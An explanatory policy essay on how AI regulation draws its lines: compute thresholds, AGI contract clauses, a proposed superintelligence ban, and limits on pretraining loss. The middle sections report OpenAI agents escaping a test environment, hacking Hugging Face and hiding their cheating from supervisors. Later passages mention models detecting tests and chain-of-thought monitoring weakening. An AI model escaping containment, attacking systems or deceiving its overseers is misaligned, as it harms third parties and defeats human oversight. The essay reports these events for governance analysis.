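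Misses become more common as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when California passed its law in September 2025 will take less than the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2027. Cheaper chips also let more companies cross both thresholds with models that are no longer remarkable. Heim and Koessler therefore think it isn't obvious whether an update should raise or lower a threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the growing burden on small developers, or evidence that models of a certain size are harmless, would be a reason to raise it.

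They also recommended counting only pretraining, because the later stages usually added about 1% to the total and at most about 14%. But a recital to the EU's Act also includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the production of synthetic training data, and California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The broader count has turned out to be the better choice, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning.

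### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She wrote that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two before. For example, she noted that Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) outperformed Falcon 180B (2023). By the 6 × N × D rule, training the Llama model took 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the 3.8 × 10^24 used for Falcon.

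Developers can improve a model without adding much to its training compute, for example by choosing better data or giving it tools such as a search engine. Hooker argued that scaling laws don't justify the threshold, because they predict a model's loss, not whether it can do something harmful. She also complained that governments hadn't explained why danger should begin at the numbers they chose. When she wrote, no known model had reached 10^26 FLOP, so nobody could have had evidence about what such models did.

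Hooker suggested replacing the fixed threshold with one that changes as the field does, such as a percentile of the models released each year, and combining compute with other measures of risk. A percentile threshold would rise as training runs grew. But it would always cover some models, even in a year when none was dangerous, and a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would be covered.

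Heim and Koessler replied that she had misunderstood the purpose of the thresholds and misdescribed the laws that use them. Much of her evidence is indeed weak against thresholds used as filters. Llama 3 8B's win over Falcon 180B, for example, isn't a problem for a filter, because both models were trained with well under 10^25 FLOP and were far from the best of their time.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, is a more serious case. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. A regulator who relied on the threshold alone would have ignored it, even though it competed with leading American models of that year.

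*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had commissioned from expert advisers, made a similar complaint in June 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, the report argues that static thresholds are both too narrow and too broad, and that scrutiny should depend on a model's behaviour and use. A small model that helps people write malicious software would then attract attention, while a large one that only analyses business data might not. This approach describes the danger better, but a company would have to build a model before it knew which rules applied. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on an earlier draft, defended thresholds as a way to keep regulation narrow, but agreed that numerical ones are especially likely to become obsolete.

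### Thinking for longer after training

Reasoning models created a problem for training thresholds that barely existed when the EU set its own. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord observed that developers were getting better results from their models by letting them work on each question for longer. This uses inference compute, which a training threshold doesn't count. A model that was safe to ignore after training could therefore become dangerous later, when somebody runs it with more inference compute.

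Suppose that having a model do a hundred times as much thinking improves its answers as much as training it with ten times the compute, although the true rate varies from task to task. A developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of California's threshold. A customer who pays for a hundred times the usual amount of thinking gets roughly the answers that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have given, but the compute counted under the law is still 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Each answer adds almost nothing to the developer's total use of compute. For a model with 70 billion parameters, an answer of 100,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a billionth of its training compute.

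Developers can also use inference to make better training data. They run one model for a long time on each question to get good answers, then train a second model to give similar answers quickly. They can repeat the process with later models. The EU's recital would count the compute used to produce this data. California's definition doesn't mention it, so a regulator and a developer could disagree about whether a model exceeds the threshold.

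Cost limits the danger that Ord describes. Someone who needs a model to do a hundred times the usual amount of thinking has to pay for it on every attempt, so the strongest version of a model is available mainly to rich customers and to the company that made it. This is more reassuring about misuse than about loss of control, because an AI company is rich and likely to give its own agents large budgets. The American order of 2023 addressed part of this problem by also requiring reports from anyone who owned a large enough computing cluster, whatever they used it for.

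### Claude models below the threshold

The best test so far of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP came in December 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who had helped write the 2020 scaling-law paper, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier of what AI could do.

Companies sell small, cheap models beside their best ones, so it is unsurprising that most of the models were below the threshold. More importantly, some of those below it were among the leaders. SB 53 is meant to make companies disclose the risks of leading models, but it requires a transparency report only for a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but it can choose whether to publish reports for the models below it.

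Improved algorithms could explain how this happened. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 achieves what would have taken 8 × 10^26 two years earlier. The legislators' threshold stayed the same, and the kind of model they had in mind came to need less compute than the threshold.

McCandlish's statement leaves out details that a regulator would want to know. McCandlish doesn't identify the models or say how far below the threshold they were, and a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would call for a smaller correction than one at 2 × 10^25. The statement covers only models that Anthropic released, while SB 53 also deals with risks from models that a company uses internally. The method of counting also matters, because if a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP wrote much of the training data for one trained with 5 × 10^25, some of the second model's ability comes from compute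 that isn't included in its own total. An early version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this by covering smaller models that learned from a frontier model and cost more than $5 million.

This is less of a problem for the European threshold. The EU's duties still apply to models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the Commission can designate models trained with less.

### The Hugging Face hack and California's reviews

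In summer 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California considered the incident below SB 53's "reporting threshold", which may not refer to the compute threshold. The law defines a critical safety incident largely by deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, so a break-in that hurt nobody could fall outside the definition however much compute the model had used, and lowering the compute threshold would not change that.

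Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But both bills used a threshold of 10^26 operations. They differed mainly in the duties they set, as SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 as well, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

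Newsom ordered a review in September with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and agents that worked together to defeat companies' security. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the resulting report, published in November, proposes that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The report also proposes a power to cap AI that designs its own successors. On December 1 Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

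Most of these proposals concern what companies must do, and standards for all AI companies would make the threshold less important. California's Department of Technology reviews the threshold separately. Each year it must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", and California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives January 1, 2027, as the first deadline. Under SB 53, the department is to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that a developer can apply before training begins. Heim and Koessler find these same virtues in compute, so the department will probably find it easier to recommend a different number than a different measure.

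### The quarrel over 10^25

Anthropic wants a federal law with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that the rule would burden small companies and independent developers, who can't spread the cost of compliance as easily as Anthropic. The leading models, which supposedly justify the rule, take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

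Sacks is right that the compute threshold alone would cover small companies. At the prices assumed above, 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. But Anthropic's proposal covers only large developers, so a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have no new duties until it became one.

McCandlish's disclosure also weakens the comparison with 10^27. If some frontier models used less than 10^26 FLOP, they exceed the proposed threshold by less than a factor of ten, and a threshold close to 10^27 would not cover them. With algorithms improving threefold each year, a tenfold margin lasts about two years. The disclosure supports Anthropic's case for a lower threshold, but a lower threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law.

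Sacks's worry still holds in a weaker form. Legislators could later lower the size at which a developer counts as large, although in California they raised it. Small companies also build products on models whose weights (the trained parameters) large developers give away, and they would suffer if compliance costs made those developers stop. The harm from covering too many models depends on how demanding the law's duties are. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Covering too many models is a small mistake in a law of that kind, but it would be an expensive one if the law required months of outside testing before release.

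The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the same trade-off and argues that the definition should change as the technology does. The European Commission has the authority to make such changes, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

A law that already takes the developer's size into account could drop its compute threshold. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their rules would apply to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, whatever the size of a particular training run.

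They argue that much of the danger comes from how a company behaves, including how it protects its models from theft, what it lets them do internally, and whether it acts on warnings from its staff. A law about individual models is an awkward way to regulate this behavior. Banking regulators supervise a bank as a whole and don't wait for it to make a loan above a certain size. A rule about companies also avoids most of the disputes about counting. Anthropic would be subject to it whether its next model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP or 5 × 10^26, and money moved from training to inference would still be part of a company's spending. The Hugging Face hack fits this approach well, because the agents escaped during a test, before any customer was involved.

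Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and would instead cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. A ballot measure proposed in California would create a state commission to regulate "frontier AI companies" above a certain scale, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

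A revenue test like California's misses a well-funded company that has no product to sell yet, as was the case with Safe Superintelligence. Spending is a better test because a company has to spend money to develop a powerful model. But spending can be harder for outsiders to check, and companies could divide the work among partners to stay below the limit. A spending test would also cover a large firm that uses its research budget for harmless products, unless the law specified the kind of research.

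The greatest weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is the one that Hooker found in compute thresholds. A small company with an efficient method, or a group that removes the safeguards from a freely available model, could do serious harm without spending much. The approach suits dangers that only the richest developers can create, at least at first, such as losing control of a new and very powerful system, but it is a poor fit for dangers that spread as the technology gets cheaper. A regulator who supervises a whole company also has to decide which of its models to examine first, and compute is one of the few things anyone can measure about a model that is still in training.

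## Contracts and bills that draw the line at general intelligence or superintelligence

A rule can also apply when a machine becomes generally intelligent, however much compute its developer used. OpenAI and Microsoft put such a rule in a commercial contract, where only money and technology rights were at stake. In September 2026, two American lawmakers introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence outright and punish violators with prison.

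### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise some by licensing its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. That phrase meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. This fit OpenAI's charter, which promised that AGI would benefit all of humanity.

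OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. That is too vague to decide who owns what, because it doesn't specify which work counts or who measures it. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

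Profit is measurable, but it is a poor guide to intelligence. A chatbot that showed advertisements to a billion people might meet the test, while a system that made great scientific discoveries would not if OpenAI gave the discoveries away. The phrase "ability to generate" also leaves some vagueness, because the companies could disagree about how much a system would earn. The test has little to do with danger, since a model could become capable of attacking power grids years before it earned $100 billion.

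The companies also had to settle who would decide whether AGI had arrived. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone had held that power, and it had a financial interest in the answer. For example, if OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft a fifth of it until AGI arrived, declaring AGI would save OpenAI $10 billion a year.

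OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft on October 28, 2025, under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The agreement also reduced what depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft would keep its licence for models and products until 2032 even if the panel verified AGI sooner. But upon verification it would lose its exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to the confidential methods OpenAI used to develop models. Access to the methods would end in 2030 at the latest. The agreement also used the computation framing. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI on its own before anyone had declared it, limits on training compute would apply to the resulting models.

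Arbitrators often settle disputes without a precise definition. But this panel would have had to give a yes-or-no answer about something that most researchers regard as a matter of degree, and billions of dollars would have depended on the answer.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged, but two months later they replaced the arrangement. Under the new terms, set out in OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft's licence lasts until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from that phrase that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, reads it the same way.

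The companies replaced a test of intelligence with dates and a sum of money. Just over four months later, OpenAI's president said he believed the company had reached AGI with Astra. His statement had no effect on what OpenAI owed, though it could have started an expensive dispute under the old terms. Both companies had excellent lawyers and access to the models, and they had tried a definition based on work, another based on profit, and a panel before settling on a contract that didn't depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. This is some evidence that the concept is hard to use in law, although the companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers.

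### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released Astra, and introduced it on September 23. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that lawmakers in Britain were also pursuing a ban.

The American bill's definition of superintelligence changed between the two dates. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a "broad range of domains or tasks". Most researchers call a system that matches people AGI, so anyone who agreed with OpenAI's president about Astra would have had to conclude that this version banned Astra. The bill they introduced sets a higher standard. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*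 (Stan, 2026), a system must beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever its other abilities.

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them report that they include the ability to:

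- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive people
- modify its own functions

Astra probably has several of these. Hacking is the clearest case, since OpenAI itself judged the model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. The evidence on research is also strong. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

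The best evidence of deception comes from the attack on Hugging Face. More than a thousand OpenAI agents took part, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and they tried to hide their cheating while acknowledging to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors. But the bill's wording may also cover more ordinary deception. Any good language model can write a convincing lie if asked, and poker programs have bluffed professionals for years.

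It is less certain that Astra has the other two traits. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it took precautions against the model helping novices make biological weapons, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. Whether Astra can modify its own functions depends on what counts as a function. An agent that edits its own saved instructions changes its later behavior but not the model's trained parameters. However, one trait is enough to make a system illegal, so Astra would be illegal even without these two.

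### Whether the bill outlaws today's AI

Reason, a libertarian magazine, makes this its main criticism and cites the sponsors' press release. The sponsors wrote there that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Reason adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

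Recklessness is a serious problem here because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A team that found on the first day of testing that its model could hack would already possess a banned system. Prosecutors could argue that the team had been reckless, because every recent model of that size had been able to hack.

The sponsors could accept most of this. They think the leading companies are building something they can't control, and they want the companies to stop. Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control, and he compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Casar said that no other industry works through voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial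 superintelligence*, quotes supporters of the bill at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom expects the current path to end in an existential catastrophe.

But Reason's point does expose a conflict within the proposal. Its sponsors say the halt to advanced AI would last only until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and clear rules, after which companies could apply for a charter. If the ban on precursor traits is permanent and covers every model that can hack or help with AI research, the department would have few advanced models left to approve. The sponsors' first summary suggests a milder system, in which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Casar also said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but researchers seeking those breakthroughs might well want a model that is good at automating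 research.

The temporary pause is defined by computation rather than intelligence. It covers systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same number as the EU's threshold. This is sensible because the pause would start at once, and companies would need to know on the first day whether it applied to them.

Some people who want strong regulation also think the bill goes too far. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for an AI agency since 2023 and sees a case for a pause that might last years. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes a permanent ban. The bill is also unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

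### Casar's narrower ban

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. He then told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this alone should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. The day before his post, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI's contribution to the research.

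A ban on recursive self-improvement would regulate how a company does its research rather than how intelligent its model is. Inspectors could look at who wrote the code, chose the experiments and approved the results, which is easier than deciding whether a machine has surpassed humanity. The ban would also directly address the fear of an intelligence explosion.

The term still needs a definition, and Sanders and Casar's bill uses it only once, without defining it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reports that the term often refers to full automation, with no human intervention. Nobody is doing that yet, because people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. A company could evade a ban on full automation by paying one employee to approve whatever the AI proposed. But a ban on any use of AI in AI research would cover even a programmer who uses a model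 to complete a line of code.

Legislators could choose a point in between, such as a maximum share of research that AI may do without close supervision, but a company could reach that limit quickly. GovAI cites Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The ratio of automated work to other work rose from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 3, doubling roughly every month. If that continued, the automated share would pass 50% in October 2026 and 90% in January 2027. Two measurements are a weak basis for a trend, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate. But if progress is anywhere near this fast, how soon Congress passes the law matters more than the exact percentage it sets.

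### Measuring general intelligence for a court

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is one of the most serious attempts to make AGI measurable, so it is a good test of whether a law could use the concept. They scored two models out of 10 on each ability, with full marks for the level of a well-educated adult:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
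| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The table shows that GPT-5 scored 36 out of 40 (90%) on the first four abilities but 21 out of 60 (35%) on the other six. A legislator will therefore conclude that GPT-5 was close to an adult's level if they think of intelligence as knowledge and reasoning, but far from it if they also include memory and perception.

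In February 2026, a few weeks after Hassabis said that AI was nowhere near human-level AGI, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2026). They argue that current language models are generally intelligent, even though the models are not perfect and don't think as people do. In their view, people hold machines to a standard that no human meets. Nobody is an expert in every field and everybody makes mistakes, but we still judge one another to be generally intelligent from what we do and say, and they want to judge machines the same way. They point to results such as gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and to an experiment in which judges who chatted by text with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time.

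The two sides mostly agree about what the models can do, but disagree about whether lacking one ability disqualifies a system from counting as generally intelligent. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but still scored above average on intelligence tests. He would count as generally intelligent under Chen and colleagues' approach. A system with his disability could score at most 90 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, even if it surpassed every living person at everything else.

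Whether GPT-5 counts as an AGI therefore depends on the test. It is one by Chen and colleagues' argument, but Hendrycks and colleagues put it only a little over halfway there, and under the profit test the answer would depend on whether it could earn $100 billion. A prosecutor could argue that it met Sanders and Casar's first definition because it matched people across a broad range of tasks, while a defence lawyer could argue that it failed the definition they introduced because it fell short of an ordinary educated adult in eight abilities out of ten.

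Hendrycks and colleagues' scale also cannot identify superintelligence, because it stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 scored the full 10 points in mathematics, and a model that solved problems no mathematician could solve would score the same. A court deciding whether a system *exceeds* people in most domains would need a different test, and would have to choose which people to compare it with. Language models already translate between more languages than any person speaks, but a specialist in one pair of languages may still translate a difficult poem better.

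Developers can also change the result by adding tools. A model that can't store memories can partly make up for this by keeping notes in a file and reading them before each task. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such workarounds as hiding the weakness, which makes sense if the aim is to understand the model. A regulator should care more about what the whole system can do, including any notes it keeps. In their first summary, Sanders and Casar tried to deal with this by covering systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the human level. That would prevent a company from staying legal by leaving out one ability and adding it later, but it would require a court to judge a system that nobody had built.

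Courts work with vague concepts such as reasonable care and monopoly, whose meaning becomes clearer as cases accumulate. The meaning of general intelligence could become clearer in the same way if the law imposed only duties such as testing and reporting. The concept is a much worse basis for a crime, because American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. A developer facing 20 years in prison could show that leading experts disagree about whether its model is covered.

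### Why someone might still draw the line there

Supporters of a ban can reply that a rule should address the danger itself, even if that makes the rule less precise. They fear a system that could overpower humanity, which is what the bill's second definition describes. It would apply to such a system whether its developer used 10^27 FLOP or 10^24, and whether its ability came from training or from long reasoning afterwards. Gains in algorithmic efficiency, which make a compute threshold obsolete, would not make this definition less accurate. The definition also avoids the argument over general intelligence, because a narrow system could meet it.

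The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly in this way. It bans toxic chemicals unless they are meant for permitted purposes, and separately lists chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, the Novichoks were not yet listed, but the general ban covered them. Governments added them to the lists the following year. A law on AI could similarly combine a broad ban on superintelligence with a list of measurable signs for inspectors that could be revised without reopening the ban. Sanders and Casar's bill has both parts, but it makes the signs themselves crimes, so a trait that should lead to an inspection leads to a prison sentence instead.

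The timing of a ban is a harder problem. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning. But a ban that applied only to finished superintelligence might take effect too late to enforce, since the system might be able to resist or hide. Legislators therefore have to forbid something that comes earlier, and the earlier it comes, the more AI they will forbid that is harmless.

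The comparison with chemical weapons also fails when it comes to testing. A laboratory can find out whether a new compound is toxic by testing a small amount, but nobody can safely test whether an AI system is able to disempower humanity, because the only conclusive evidence would be the system doing so. An inspector would have to infer this ability from lesser ones, such as how well the system hacks, deceives its testers and carries out long plans, and would need new tests whenever models became too capable for the old ones.

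## OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss and Anthropic's reply

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit based on how well AI models predict text after the first stage of training. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI companies compare their models on this measure and agree not to pass certain scores until they can monitor AI better. The limit depends neither on how many operations a developer uses nor on whether a model counts as generally intelligent. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4. He also wants companies to pace frontier development, but he thinks a limit on this score alone would have serious faults.

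Both men published figures that AI companies normally keep secret. OpenAI has tracked its score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it helps competitors but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that.

### Prediction and compression

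The score is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. A model reads a text that was not in its training data and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. For a text of N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and ln is the natural logarithm. Raising e to the power of the result gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.

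Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model gives "really" a probability of 5%, "like" 40% and "chocolate" 2%, the negative logarithms are 3.00, 0.92 and 3.91. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 2.61, which makes the perplexity about 13.6. A better model that gives "chocolate" 8% and the other words the same probabilities has a log-perplexity of 2.15 and a perplexity of about 8.5.

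Pachocki describes language models as compressors, because a good predictor can also make files smaller. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, showed in 1948 that a token with probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so likely tokens take little space. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test. That score equals 1.43 bits per token, so a million tokens of the test text would fit into about 179 kilobytes. A later model that scored 0.76 would need about 137 kilobytes.

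Predicting text is connected to intelligence because some text is hard to predict. A weak model can learn that an opening bracket needs a closing one. But when a programmer has written down the expected result of a calculation, a model can predict that number reliably only by doing something equivalent to the calculation. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, it has to learn harder ones to improve further. Pachocki thinks that this process produces most of the intelligence in modern AI, that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence, and that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly from progress on compression.

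His view has some theoretical support. An ideal compressor would find the shortest program that produces a text, and the length of that program is the same kind of quantity as the K in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. But no program can calculate K in general, so nobody can say how close a model is to the ideal.

### Pachocki's proposal

GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the model that scored about 0.76 was the one that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and says that developers may not be testing for them. (A log-perplexity of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, so a model in that range would be about as unsure of the next token as someone calling a coin toss.)

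He also expects the main ways of checking a model's behaviour to get worse, including chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Another problem is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. He therefore proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage that Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes in full. Companies would commit not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, and further limits would follow.

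Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or who would measure compliance, and several OpenAI employees stressed the same day that this was not yet a specific proposal. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, companies that kept their promise would be stuck at the first limit, under growing pressure to accept weak evidence.

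### Why loss belongs to both framings

Some people track the compute used in a training run, while those who worry about general intelligence want to know what the resulting model can do. Loss is an intermediate measure that falls when a developer uses more compute, but also when the developer finds a better algorithm or better data.

Suppose one company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP using old methods, and another reaches the same loss with 10^25 FLOP using methods ten times as efficient. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cover only the first company, but a limit on loss would treat them alike. That makes a limit on loss more practical now that Anthropic has trained leading models with less compute than California's threshold. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who calls perplexity "directionally much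 better than just compute" because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

For the same reason, a limit on loss could apply to an intelligence explosion driven by software, which would not show up in the size of training runs. Pachocki says the measure works "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process".

He also offers it as a shared benchmark for general intelligence. It avoids some of the difficulties that OpenAI and Microsoft had with their contract, because nobody has to compare a machine with a well-educated adult or decide which jobs count. But the number is hard to interpret. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Someone who had known in 2023 that a model would one day score 0.76 could not have deduced that it would solve open problems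 in mathematics.

Pachocki listed this detachment from practical tests among four difficulties with his own proposal. A second is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.60, then going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.30, the same step removes only 17%. The step would presumably be a much larger advance in the first case, but the scores would be the same in both.

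Forecasters may not need loss to predict results on familiar tests. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) predicted benchmark accuracy directly from the training budget. A simple power law worked well on several popular tests, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed. But this method works only for tests that already exist, and Pachocki is most worried about abilities that nobody is testing for.

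### The sudden fall in 2026

OpenAI published pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

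The difference matters for Pachocki's forecast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

Cotra and colleagues call the acceleration very striking and discuss what further data would help explain it. METR had already attributed most of an acceleration at Anthropic to AI's contribution to the research. OpenAI's curve could be another sign of the same feedback, but there are less dramatic explanations.

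According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The test consists of code, which developers have concentrated on in recent training, so newer models could have become much better at predicting code without improving as much at everything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admitted having only a small amount of held-out data.

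Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against the worry about code. He measured the loss of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) on code, on web pages and on a miscellaneous set of texts. The three losses were closely correlated. But those models came from other companies, and he wasn't testing whether OpenAI's curve bends where it seems to. OpenAI could answer Ord better by publishing its models' loss on ordinary prose.

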